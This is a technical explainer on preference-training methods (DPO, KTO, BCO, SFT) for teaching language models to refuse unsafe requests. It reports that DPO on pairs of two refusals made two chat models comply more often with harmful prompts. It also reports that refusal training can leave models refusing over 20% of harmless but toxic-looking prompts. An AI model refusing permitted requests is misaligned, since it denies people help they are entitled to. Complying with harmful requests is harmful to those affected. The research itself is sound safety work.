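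Real hidden vectors have thousands of entries, and training changes the output vectors too. Razin and colleagues prove a general version for one prompt and one-token answers. The more the preferred token's output vector aligns with the dispreferred token's, the more strongly training pushes the preferred token's probability down. Among the other tokens, the largest gains go to those whose output vectors align best with the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's. The researchers also split this difference into a part along the preferred token's vector and a part at right angles to it. The second part was longer for every pair they list. For "No" and "Never" on Gemma-2B, it had length 3.14, compared with 0.16 for the first part, so training on this pair pushed the model in a direction almost perpendicular to the output vector for "No".

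Whole responses follow a similar rule. The gradient of a response's log probability is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that response more likely as fast as possible. Write g⁺ for the preferred response's gradient and g⁻ for the other's. One small DPO step changes the preferred response's log probability in proportion to

‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩

where ‖g⁺‖² is the squared length of g⁺ and ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is the dot product. The preferred response therefore loses probability whenever the overlap between the gradients is larger than the squared length of its own. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this "gradient entanglement" and uses it to explain why the two responses in a pair so often rise or fall together. Two refusals with much the same meaning are likely to have overlapping gradients, because a change that makes one more likely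 tends to do the same for the other.

### Two chat models that learned to comply

Razin and colleagues then ran a realistic version of safety training. They tried to make two small chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a test collection of 450 unsafe requests. They used 435 of these, about 370 for training and the remaining 15% for testing.

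For each prompt, the researchers sampled two responses from the model at temperature 1. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both responses had the same label, a general-purpose reward model chose between them. More than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. The researchers then trained each model for one pass through its own pairs.

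| | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate before DPO | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| Refusal rate after DPO | 54.8% | 33.4% |
| Average change in log probability of preferred responses | −59.2 | −48.1 |

These refusal rates are for the training prompts, and rates on the test prompts fell similarly. Helpfulness can't explain the result, because the researchers included no harmless prompts and aimed only for refusal. The large changes in log probability are for whole responses. A fall of 48 spread evenly over 200 tokens makes each token only about 21% less likely.

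Poor choices of winners don't explain the failure either. The researchers got similar results when they broke the ties at random instead of with the reward model, so a better judge of tone would probably not have prevented it.

They also trained each model on the pairs of two refusals and, separately, on the pairs of two non-refusals. In both cases, the preferred responses became less likely and refusal rates fell much as they had on the full dataset. It isn't very surprising that a model complies more after training on two non-refusals, because the preferred response is a non-refusal. The run on two refusals is more troubling because, if the judge labelled the responses correctly, the model learned to give harmful answers from training data that contained none.

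Training on a preference pair for one prompt can also make the preferred response to another prompt less likely. Razin and colleagues show this in their analysis of one-token answers, and it is most obvious when the response preferred on one prompt is dispreferred on the other. This could happen often with refusals because they are formulaic. A stock phrase such as "I can't help with that" may be preferred on one prompt and dispreferred on the next, depending on what else the model generated. In the same analysis, a pair can have this effect even if it shares no answer with the other pair. Adding refusal pairs for the most dangerous prompts may therefore weaken refusals to other prompts.

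### A score for similar pairs

To find the pairs that cause displacement, Razin and colleagues devised the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden vectors that the model uses to predict each token of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the dispreferred response. Then

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score means a more similar pair and a greater risk of displacement. The formula resembles the gradient rule with its sign reversed and hidden vectors in place of gradients. It simplifies an exact expression in which each dot product between two hidden vectors has its own weight, between −2 and 2. The researchers set all the weights to 1 after finding that about 69% were positive. Computing the score requires one pass of the model over the data and no training.

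Response length distorts the score. For Llama-3-8B on one common dataset, over 99% of the dot products between hidden vectors were positive, so a long dispreferred response adds many positive terms and raises the score. For the safety data, the researchers therefore replaced the sums with averages over tokens, M⁺ and M⁻, giving the length-normalized score ⟨M⁺, M⁻⟩ − ‖M⁺‖².

In a made-up example, a polite refusal has the average vector (2, 1), a curt refusal has (2, 0.5) and a harmful answer has (0.5, 1). Preferring the polite refusal to the curt one gives a score of 4.5 − 5 = −0.5. Preferring it to the harmful answer gives 2 − 5 = −3, and the lower score means that the two responses are more distinct.

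The researchers tested the original score on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, two datasets of general chat preferences. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the score ranking. On UltraFeedback, preferred responses lost more probability the higher their group ranked, but gained probability in the lowest-scoring group. Displacement wasn't predicted by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, or by a comparison of only the last hidden vectors. A developer therefore can't rule out a problem just because two refusals use different words.

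### What prevented the fall in refusals

On the safety data, pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher length-normalized scores than pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal. Razin and colleagues trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. They compared this with adding an SFT term to the DPO loss and with using "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, in which human raters had labelled one response a refusal and the other a non-refusal.

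| Training | Effect on refusal rate | Change in preferred log probability, Gemma | Change in preferred log probability, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | Large fall | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with an SFT term, all pairs | No fall | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on gold pairs | No fall | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on the 5% least similar pairs | Rise, larger than with the SFT term | −45.7 | −27.7 |

Filtering improved refusals more than the SFT term did, yet the preferred refusals still lost probability. When the toy model learned to prefer "No" to "Yes", the probability of "No" also fell, but the probability of "Never", another refusal, rose. The log probability of the preferred responses alone is therefore a poor guide to safety, and developers should sample from the trained model and count how often it refuses.

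Five percent of about 370 pairs is only about 18, so one pass over them involves far fewer updates than a pass over the whole set and would do less damage in any case. But less training can't by itself explain why refusals rose above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs, roughly 55, gave similar results, but refusals fell again when the researchers kept more.

The SFT term adds the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred response to the DPO loss:

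DPO loss − λ · log π(y⁺|x)

Here λ sets the strength of the added term. Razin and colleagues prove that the term always pushes the preferred response's probability up, by an amount proportional to λ, though the push can be too weak to offset the DPO part. They tried values of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and chose the one that gave the most refusals on the training prompts, which was 1 for Gemma and 0.1 for Llama. A developer who can't discard refusal pairs should at least add this term. But the term also trains the model on refusals, and these experiments counted refusals only on unsafe prompts, so they can't show whether the models began to refuse harmless ones.

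The comparison with gold pairs isn't quite even, because the researchers trained on gold pairs at a fifth of the learning rate. Gold pairs also require a response that complies with each unsafe request, which the most dangerous prompts don't have. Here, another model wrote the complying responses.

Current practice has moved towards dropping ties instead of breaking them. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) sort responses into five verdicts, from helpful compliance down to harmful compliance, and build a pair only if the two verdicts differ, so two justified refusals never form a pair. After DPO on 465 pairs, their model's refusal rate on toxic prompts went from 86.1% to 85.0%, averaged over five runs, while its refusal rate on harmless but suspicious-looking prompts fell from 45.2% to 40.8%. There was no collapse like the one on SORRY-Bench.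 This result is consistent with the explanation but does not test it, because they used a different model and different prompts and had no run with the ties left in.

### Rival explanations

Not everyone agrees that similar pairs are the main cause of displacement. In 2024, Ren and Sutherland proposed another cause, the "squeezing effect", which concerns only the push against the dispreferred response. When training lowers the probability of a response that is already very unlikely, most of the freed probability goes to whatever was already most likely, and everything else becomes less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) develops this account. DPO keeps pushing dispreferred responses down, and the effect gets stronger as they become less likely. The preferred response can then lose probability too.

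Razin and colleagues object that Ren and Sutherland studied a simplified model in which the hidden vectors are fixed and only the output vectors can change. They prove that in such a model, training on a single pair of one-token answers can't lower the preferred token's probability, because the upward push on it outweighs the squeezing. They think displacement requires the hidden vectors to move, as in the toy example above. However, their proof covers only one training pair, and the later account concerns effects that build up over many pairs and several passes through the data.

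Both explanations could be right, for different stages or different data. For pairs of refusals, the evidence favours the similarity explanation. When the model nearly always refuses a prompt, its most likely response is a refusal, so squeezing alone should make it refuse in fewer ways, not comply. Squeezing seems more relevant when the rejected response, such as a harmful answer taken from another model, is very unlikely from the start.

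*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one training step on a single pair made the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, as intended. Responses similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely, and the paper suggests that this "semantic spillover" between pairs may cause displacement in larger datasets. The gain after one step is compatible with the one-token results of Razin and colleagues, because they trained on one pair for up to 100 steps. Whether the preferred response becomes more or less likely at first also depends on the pair.

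*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) points out that even when one response is safe and the other harmful, DPO training slows down as the gap between their log probabilities widens. With β at 0.1, a pair has a weight of 0.5 at the start of training, but less than 0.01 once the gap has grown by 50. If most of that growth came from making the harmful answer less likely, the model may be barely more likely to refuse than it was at the start.

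### Newer remedies

Most of the remedies proposed since 2024 change the loss. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) follows from the squeezing explanation and weakens the push against a rejected response once that response has become very unlikely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the DPO loss with SquaredPO, which consistently reduced displacement on summarisation and general chat data. SquaredPO did slightly better than DPO on coding tasks, worse on science and mathematics, and about the same elsewhere. These results don't show what either loss would do with two refusals, where the probability might still go to a harmful answer.

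The SFT term remains the simplest fix. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) finds that the fall in preferred responses largely disappears when the loss includes this term, although the study had no run without it. It also cites Li (2026), who found that none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correcting for multiple comparisons. That is a reason to try the SFT term before a more elaborate loss.

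Another approach is to train differently on pairs whose two responses are similar in quality. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses DPO on pairs with clearly different quality ratings, then SFT on the preferred response from each remaining pair. On UltraFeedback, about 12% of the pairs went to SFT, and the resulting models did better on chat benchmarks than models trained with DPO on all the pairs. If two refusals were rated equally, this rule would keep one as an SFT example and ignore the other. This avoids displacement, because SFT has no dispreferred response to push down, but the developer has to watch for false refusals. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also separates out the pairs with small differences and trains on them with a separate method.

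Razin and colleagues left open whether filtering by the CHES score would help with general chat data. Displacement in ordinary chat is probably often harmless because many different answers are acceptable, so a filter could discard useful data to prevent a harmless effect. The score looks better suited to safety data, where similar responses can differ in whether they refuse or comply.

Making the two responses in a pair as different as possible can also make the model less safe. *More is Less* (2025) finds that safety is much worse when the preferred answers come from a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, and the rejected ones from the model in training than when both come from the model in training. A simple classifier could easily separate the preferred from the rejected responses in the mixed data, which suggests that the model learned superficial differences in style rather than what makes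 an answer unsafe. The two responses need to differ in whether they are harmful, and as little as possible in anything else.

### How far the result reaches

The safety experiment used 435 prompts from one benchmark and two models released in 2024, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, both far weaker than current ones. There seems to be no published attempt to repeat it with refusal pairs on a newer or larger model. Displacement is well established, since several groups have found it under DPO. The evidence that displacement can turn refusals into harmful answers is much more limited and comes mainly from this experiment.

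Razin and colleagues don't claim that training a model to prefer one refusal to another always makes it more likely to comply, and they note that many developers have used DPO successfully. Their theory describes how probabilities change at a given moment in training, not over a whole run, and doesn't predict in general which responses will become more likely. A larger model with more thorough safety training might shift from one refusal to another without ever complying.

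Even so, a developer gains little by taking the risk of training on pairs of refusals. Such a pair can teach the model at most which refusal is better, and a developer who cares about that can score refusals individually. Dropping these pairs takes little extra work because sorting the prompts has already produced the necessary refusal labels, but it leaves the all-refusal prompts out of training. Methods that learn from single responses could bring those prompts back in. KTO is the best known of these methods, but Razin and colleagues did not test it and left open whether it also causes displacement.

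## Learning from single responses labelled good or bad

A developer who has 5,000 refusals and no harmful answers to pair with them can still label each refusal "good". Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on examples that each contain one prompt, one response and a label of good or bad. No two examples need to share a prompt.

The name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain outcomes. People treat a result as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and they weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. In experiments with money, the median participant weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily. Ethayarajh and colleagues built a training objective that also has a reference point, a curve that flattens for large gains and losses, and separate weights for good and bad examples.

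### The KTO loss

KTO starts from the implicit reward of a response, here without the factor β:

r = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

The reward is 0 at the start of training. If a 100-token refusal has a reward of 20, its average token is about 22% more likely than at the start.

The reference point, z₀, is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. It equals the average implicit reward of the responses that the model would now generate, and it is never negative. KTO compares r with z₀ and gives the example a value:

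Good response: v = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀))

Bad response: v = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r))

The constants λ_D and λ_U are the weights for good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) examples. The loss for an example is its weight minus its value. At the start of training, r and z₀ are 0, so with both weights at 1, every example has a value of 0.5 and a loss of 0.5. The loss falls towards 0 as the reward for a good response rises above z₀ or the reward for a bad response drops below it.

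Calculating z₀ exactly would require sampling from the model at every step, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead shift the responses in each small batch by one place, so each prompt gets the next prompt's response and the last prompt gets the first response. They average the log ratios of these mismatched pairs and replace a negative average with 0. If three mismatched pairs have log ratios of 4, −1 and 3, then z₀ is 2 for all three examples in the batch. The researchers avoid the matched pairs because people often picked those responses for being clearly good or clearly bad, so their rewards are unusually large.

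The mismatched pairs show whether training has made a response more likely in general or only after its own prompt. If the model learns to answer everything cheerfully, the mismatched answers also become more likely, so z₀ rises along with r and the loss doesn't improve. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this forces the model to learn what makes a particular response good. However, their training treats z₀ as a constant at each step, so nothing in the update itself keeps z₀ low.

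They recommend choosing the weights so that

λ_D · n_D / (λ_U · n_U) is between 1 and 1.5

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of good and bad examples. With 5,000 refusals, 500 harmful answers and λ_D at 1, λ_U should be between about 6.7 and 10. The best ratio varied with the data. It was 4:3 on a mixture of three preference datasets and 1:1 on UltraFeedback.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that giving bad examples more total weight than good ones may work better for tasks where avoiding bad outputs matters most, such as preventing toxicity, but they report no toxicity experiment. In this example, λ_U would be above 10. This weighting could also make the model worse at reasoning. When they halved the weight on good examples in a dataset with equal numbers of each, the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 30.5.

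### How much each example counts

The size of an example's push on the model depends on a gradient weight:

β · λ · σ(β(r − z₀)) · (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))

Training multiplies this weight by the gradient of the response's log probability. For a refusal with β = 0.1, λ_D = 1 and z₀ = 0, the weight at a reward of 0 is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. At a reward of 20, σ(2) is 0.881, so the weight falls to 0.1 × 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.0105.

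| Implicit reward of the refusal | Gradient weight | Share of the starting weight |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.0007 | 3% |
| 0 | 0.025 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.0105 | 42% |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 3% |

In KTO, examples with a very high or very low reward contribute almost nothing to training. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a "good" response whose reward has become very negative may be mislabelled. If a judge model mistakes a harmful answer for a refusal, and the correctly labelled examples make such answers much less likely, the mislabelled example will gradually lose its influence. DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose rewards contradict their labels, including mislabelled pairs. But KTO may also learn little from examples that are correct but hard to learn, such as a refusal of an unusual jailbreak. If this happens, the researchers suggest a lower β and more passes through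 the data.

At the first step, every example has a reward of 0 and the same gradient weight, whether the model already gives the response or would almost never give it. For stock refusals, the weight hardly changes during training, because a response's probability can't exceed 1. A refusal that starts at 10% can reach a reward of at most 2.3, and with β at 0.1, its weight is then still 99% of the starting value. Only a refusal whose exact wording was very unlikely at first can reach a reward of 20. Training on a stock refusal slows down mainly because the gradient of its log probability shrinks as the refusal becomes nearly certain, which also happens in SFT.

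A larger β flattens the curve sooner. With β at 0.5, the weight of the same stock refusal would fall by 27%. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend values between 0.1 and 0.5 for models that are already well trained, which would include most models that produce only refusals.

KTO can also cause likelihood displacement, at least with a high learning rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the implicit rewards of good and bad examples may then both decline. They suggest starting at 0.000005, several times the usual rate for DPO. *KTO Trainer*, part of the documentation for Hugging Face's widely used open-source training library TRL, recommends a lower rate, no higher than 0.000001 for most models when β is 0.1. When all the examples are refusals, there are no bad responses whose training could also make the good ones less likely, so displacement is a smaller worry than overtraining.

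### A batch that contains only refusals

The recommended weight ratio is undefined when there are no bad examples, because the formula divides by their number, n_U. Raising λ_D, the weight on good examples, then only multiplies every gradient by the same number, and common optimizers such as AdamW largely cancel that out.

The reference point causes a less obvious problem when every response in the batch is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Shifting the responses by one place gives each prompt the same refusal it had before, so the average over mismatched pairs is just the average reward of the refusals. If training raises that reward to 20, z₀ also rises to 20, and the difference between them stays at 0.

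With slightly more varied refusals, z₀ might reach 19. The gradient weight would then be 0.0249, almost the same as at the start, and the loss would have fallen only from 0.5 to 0.475. In a batch of varied responses where z₀ rose only to 2, the weight would be 0.0122 and the loss 0.142. So the loss for near-identical refusals may never fall much, even as they become far more likely. A developer who sees a flat loss might conclude that the model is learning nothing and train for longer.

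The extra training could spread refusals to other prompts. The mismatched pairs contain only dangerous prompts, so z₀ does not reflect how often the model refuses harmless ones. The data also contain no helpful answers that would make refusals less likely on harmless prompts. This is an inference from the formulas. No published experiment seems to have trained a model with KTO on refusals alone and then counted its refusals of harmless prompts.

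The first half of the inference is easy to check during training. TRL records the estimate of z₀ as "kl" and the average reward of good examples as "rewards/chosen". The recorded reward includes β, so a developer should divide it by β before comparing the two. If they rise together, the reference point is following the refusals. To detect whether refusals are spreading to harmless prompts, the developer has to sample answers to such prompts during training.

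The problem should be milder if each refusal mentions the request. A refusal to explain how to forge a passport is an unlikely reply to a question about explosives, so z₀ would follow only the wording that the refusals share. Fixing z₀ at 0 would also let the loss level off. Ethayarajh and colleagues allow this when the reference model has already had SFT on the same good examples, because their estimate then quickly approaches 0 anyway. They had ordinary data with both labels in mind. With refusals alone, the estimate might not approach 0, so the developer would have to set z₀ to 0 deliberately.

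### What the KTO experiments tested

The best-known evidence that KTO can handle missing data comes from an experiment by Ethayarajh and colleagues. In a mixture of three preference datasets, one of them Anthropic's, they labelled each preferred response good and each dispreferred one bad. They then randomly dropped a growing share of the good responses and kept all the bad ones. At the extreme, they dropped 90%, leaving one good example for every ten bad ones, and set λ_D to 13.33 and λ_U to 1. The resulting Llama-7B model still did better than one trained with DPO on the full data.

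A developer with only refusals has the opposite shortage, with plenty of good examples and no bad ones. The experiment also never removed all the examples with either label. To measure general quality, GPT-4 compared each model's response with the one in the dataset and picked the better one, considering helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness together. This comparison doesn't measure how often the model complied with dangerous requests.

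Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested KTO with only one response per prompt. On OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers, this cut the training data by 72%. The Mistral-7B model trained on the remaining examples beat the dataset's own responses in 63.1% of comparisons, compared with 65.2% for KTO with all responses and 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the one-response model may be no better than the DPO model, but it is probably not much worse.

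One experiment trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on only one response from each UltraFeedback pair. Another ran KTO on all the data with z₀ fixed at 0. The scores are for MMLU (a test of general knowledge), GSM8K and BBH.

| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 57.2 | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 58.2 | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, both responses | 58.6 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 58.0 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
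| KTO, z₀ fixed at 0 | 58.5 | 49.5 | 49.0 |

These results support training on prompts that each have a single response. They also suggest that fixing z₀ at 0 makes results worse, but not disastrously. However, the datasets still contained both good and bad responses, on different prompts, whereas a collection of refusals has one response per prompt and the same label for all of them.

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closest to the refusal-only case. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran KTO on good examples alone and compared it with SFT on the same data. The last column shows the average across six tests.

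| Training on good examples only | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.0 | 33.2 | 7.2% | 29.7 |
| KTO, β = 0.1 | 12.5 | 29.5 | 5.5% | 31.1 |
| KTO, β = 0.01 | 1.5 | 33.4 | 5.3% | 29.6 |

With β at 0.01, KTO gave much the same results as SFT. The researchers explain that a small β ties the model less closely to the reference model. It also keeps the gradient weights nearly constant. At this β, an example with a reward of 20 still has 99% of its starting weight, so KTO pushes on every response almost equally, as SFT does. The weights would also stay constant if the reference point rose with the rewards, so KTO on near-identical refusals should behave much like SFT on those refusals at any β. This experiment can't confirm that, because its good examples were ordinary answers to ordinary prompts, but it does show that KTO can run on one label without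 collapsing.

If KTO then amounts to SFT, false refusals are the main danger. Neuwinger and colleagues found that false refusals rose after SFT on refusals, even though the training data also included answers to harmless prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports a similar effect in three models trained to refuse toxic prompts using refusals written by GPT-4o. The models became much safer but refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic.

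The paper attributes this to similarity between prompts. It measures how strongly a training step on one prompt changes the model's output on another, and finds this influence particularly high between toxic prompts and similar but harmless ones throughout training. Repeated training on refusals to toxic prompts therefore makes the model more likely to refuse the harmless ones too. This explanation doesn't require a bad response in the data, so it probably applies to KTO on refusals as well.

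Another test of imbalance is slightly encouraging for developers who lack bad examples. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) adapted KTO to models that write by filling in masked words throughout a text instead of going from left to right. They removed growing shares of the good or the bad examples and adjusted the weights to keep the two groups' total influence equal. Removing good examples hurt much more than removing bad ones. But like the original experiments, this test measured how often a judge model preferred the answers, and losing bad examples may matter more for safety.

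Software guidance on whether training needs both good and bad responses has loosened without much published evidence. The documentation for TRL version 0.11.4 required at least one of each. By 2026, Hugging Face had changed this to say that a dataset should contain both "in theory", but that some users had succeeded with only one label. It advises a conservative learning rate for training on bad responses alone, but doesn't describe the users' data or how they measured success. Researchers have compared KTO with DPO on safety in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, but comparing the two methods doesn't test the effect of removing one label.

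### Binary classifier optimization

Another way to learn from single labels is to treat the language model as a classifier that separates good responses from bad ones. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, call their version BCO. Write R for the implicit reward with β included, so R = βr. The losses are

Good response: −log σ(R − δ)

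Bad response: −log σ(δ − R)

where δ is a baseline that the researchers call the reward shift. A response counts as correctly classified if its reward is on the right side of δ.

Jung and colleagues prove that, for two responses to the same prompt, the sum of these losses is always larger than the DPO loss. Minimizing the sum therefore also limits the DPO loss. The proof rests on the fact that for any numbers a and b,

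(1 + e^(−a)) · (1 + e^(−b)) = 1 + e^(−(a+b)) + e^(−a) + e^(−b)

The sum of the two classifier losses is the logarithm of (1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^(−b)), where a = R⁺ − δ, b = δ − R⁻, R⁺ and R⁻ are the rewards of the good and bad responses, and δ is the baseline. The product expands to 1 + e^(−(a+b)) + e^(−a) + e^(−b). The baseline cancels in a + b, which equals R⁺ − R⁻, so the logarithm of 1 + e^(−(a+b)) is the DPO loss. The other two terms are always positive, so the sum of the classifier losses is larger than the DPO loss. For given rewards, the sum of these two terms is smallest when δ is halfway between R⁺ and R⁻.

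Suppose the good response has a reward of 3 and the bad one has a reward of 1:

| Baseline δ | Loss, good response | Loss, bad response | Sum | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 0.13 |
| 2 (the midpoint) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.13 |

With δ at 0, nearly all of the loss comes from the bad response, although the pair is already well separated under DPO. Setting δ to the midpoint of the pair's two rewards brings the sum closer to the DPO loss. When there are no pairs, Jung and colleagues set δ halfway between the average reward of the good examples and that of the bad ones, and smooth it with a moving average to keep training stable.

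On Anthropic's preference data, KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO. The classifier loss without a shift also did worse than DPO, but with the shift it did as well or better. These tests used two models, with 1.6 and 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 as judge.

The proof assumes that the good and bad examples come from the same prompts, which is rarely true of user feedback. A model that writes well but codes badly will collect good labels on writing prompts and bad labels on coding prompts. Jung and colleagues therefore train a small classifier to estimate how likely a prompt is to come from the good set. They multiply the loss for each bad example by

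P(good set | prompt) / P(bad set | prompt)

The correction to BCO helped on the paper's own data. In one test, good answers came mostly from one task and bad answers mostly from another, with only a quarter of the data coming from prompts that had both. On the task that supplied mostly bad answers, KTO and uncorrected BCO did worse than the SFT model they started from, while corrected BCO did better. In a separate simulation of user feedback, KTO did not improve the smaller model on two of three datasets.

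The correction could do harm on dangerous prompts. Prompts that draw only harmful answers appear only in the bad set, so the small classifier may learn to recognise them. If it gives such a prompt a 2% chance of coming from the good set, the harmful answer receives a weight of 0.02/0.98, or about 2%. The answers that the developer most wants to suppress would then have almost no effect on training. This is an inference from the formula, since Jung and colleagues tested the correction only on helpfulness ratings.

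### The two baselines compared

KTO's reference point and BCO's reward shift both replace the second response in a DPO pair, but they need different data. KTO estimates its reference point by pairing prompts with responses from other examples in the batch, so it needs at least two examples, whatever their labels. BCO's shift needs an average reward for each label, so it is undefined when the data contains only refusals. KTO's recommended weight ratio is also undefined in that case.

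Jindal and colleagues use a simpler baseline, the average reward of all the training examples in the batch. It raised their win rates by 5 to 9 percentage points compared with no baseline, and it needs no extra computation. In a batch of refusals, however, the baseline is the refusals' own average reward, so it rises as their rewards rise, even if they are worded differently. The table shows what the KTO gradient weight would be under each choice of baseline if every response in the batch were the same refusal, with a log ratio of 20 and β at 0.1.

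| Baseline | Value | Gradient weight (0.025 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 0.0105 |
| KTO, from mismatched pairs | 20 | 0.025 |
| Jindal and colleagues, batch average | 20 | 0.025 |
| BCO, midpoint of good and bad averages | Undefined | Undefined |

A developer could supply a substitute for BCO's missing average. Using 0 would set the shift to half the average reward of the refusals, so the loss would still level off, but more slowly than with a fixed baseline. A developer could also limit how far the baseline can move. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) uses BCO to train a model that repairs unsafe parts of images, and keeps the moving-average baseline between −0.03 and 0.03. It also weights violent images 12 times and nude images 5 times as heavily as safe ones, much as Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest for toxicity. *GuardPaint* uses both safe and unsafe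 examples, so it doesn't test the refusal-only case. Still, a similar limit would stop KTO's reference point from following the refusals. Alternatively, a developer could train a network to predict a baseline for each prompt.

TRL also offers a KTO variant, "apo_zero_unpaired", that uses no KL estimate. Hugging Face recommends it when the good responses are better than what the model would normally produce, as carefully written refusals are for prompts that currently draw only harmful answers. Refusals sampled from a model that already gives them don't meet this condition.

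BCO and KTO also differ in how they treat hard examples. In BCO, a response labelled good keeps nearly its full weight even when its reward is far below the baseline, so a harmful answer mislabelled as good would keep influencing training. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave KTO a loss curve of this shape, its GSM8K score fell from 53.5 to 42.5. Jung and colleagues found that BCO did better than KTO on mismatched prompts, but they used different models and a different baseline, so neither result settles which curve is better for refusals.

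### When the good label is missing

Researchers have more often adapted KTO to the opposite shortage, particularly in unlearning, which aims to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. The text to forget provides bad examples, but there may be no good ones. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes a variant of KTO that trains only on the unwanted responses. It calculates the reference point from the reply "I don't know" to the same questions, but doesn't use that reply as a good example in the loss.

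Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested KTO and other methods for making a Llama 2 model forget invented authors. Their statistical test for meaningful forgetting measured how closely each resulting model matched one that had never been trained on those authors. KTO failed the test when the task was to forget 5% or 10% of the authors, even with an added loss on the data to be kept. Forgetting facts is harder than declining to state them, so this is only weak evidence about refusals.

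A developer with only refusals could calculate the reference point from a fixed, harmless reply, so that the reference point wouldn't automatically rise with the refusals. There seems to be no published test of this, and a badly chosen reply could make the reference point meaningless.

The unpaired format also offers a way to avoid the shortage, because KTO's bad examples don't have to answer the same prompts as its good ones. A developer can combine refusals of nerve-agent questions with harmful answers to milder requests, such as insults, that are safe to store. The developer can then compute the weight ratio and BCO's shift again, and the mismatched pairs gain some variety. But Jung and colleagues found that KTO made a model worse on prompts that mostly had bad labels, which is a reason for caution. A model could learn to refuse nerve-agent questions and to avoid writing insults on request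 without learning anything new about what makes an answer to either one dangerous.

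## Training on absolute scores and on refusals alone

KTO on near-identical refusals should behave much like SFT, which is simpler to run and needs no reference model. A developer with only refusals can therefore start with SFT. Alternatively, the developer can keep the reference model and give each response an absolute score, such as 1 for a good refusal. Several losses accept such scores, but some provide no training signal for a prompt whose responses all score the same.

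### SFT on refusals

The data for SFT are easy to make. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) takes harmful prompts from two public datasets and gives each one of eight fixed refusals, chosen by the prompt's ID. Nobody has to write a harmful answer. Developers usually mix the refusals with ordinary prompts and helpful answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the combined loss as

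α · (SFT loss summed over refusals) + (1 − α) · (SFT loss summed over helpful answers)

where α is between 0 and 1. A larger α favours safety and may make the model less useful. Because the formula adds up examples, their numbers matter too. With 5,000 refusals and 95,000 helpful answers, α would have to be 0.95 to give the two groups equal weight. Such a high value is probably unnecessary. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues to show that a mix with about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

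Abdolmaleki and colleagues show why SFT can work without bad examples. They start from the goal of maximizing the probability of good outcomes and derive a loss that weights each response by its probability of being good. If responses are labeled either good or bad, good ones have a weight of 1 and bad ones 0, so the loss becomes SFT on the good responses. This loss also needs no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

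The drawback is that the loss depends only on the probability of the refusals in the data. Suppose a model gives a template refusal 1% of the time, refuses in its own words 98% of the time and gives a harmful answer 1% of the time. SFT on the template raises its probability to 50% and lowers the loss from 4.6 to 0.69. The loss is the same whether the extra 49 points come entirely from the model's own refusals, which leaves the harmful answer at 1%, or from the model's own refusals and the harmful answer in proportion, which halves the harmful answer's probability.

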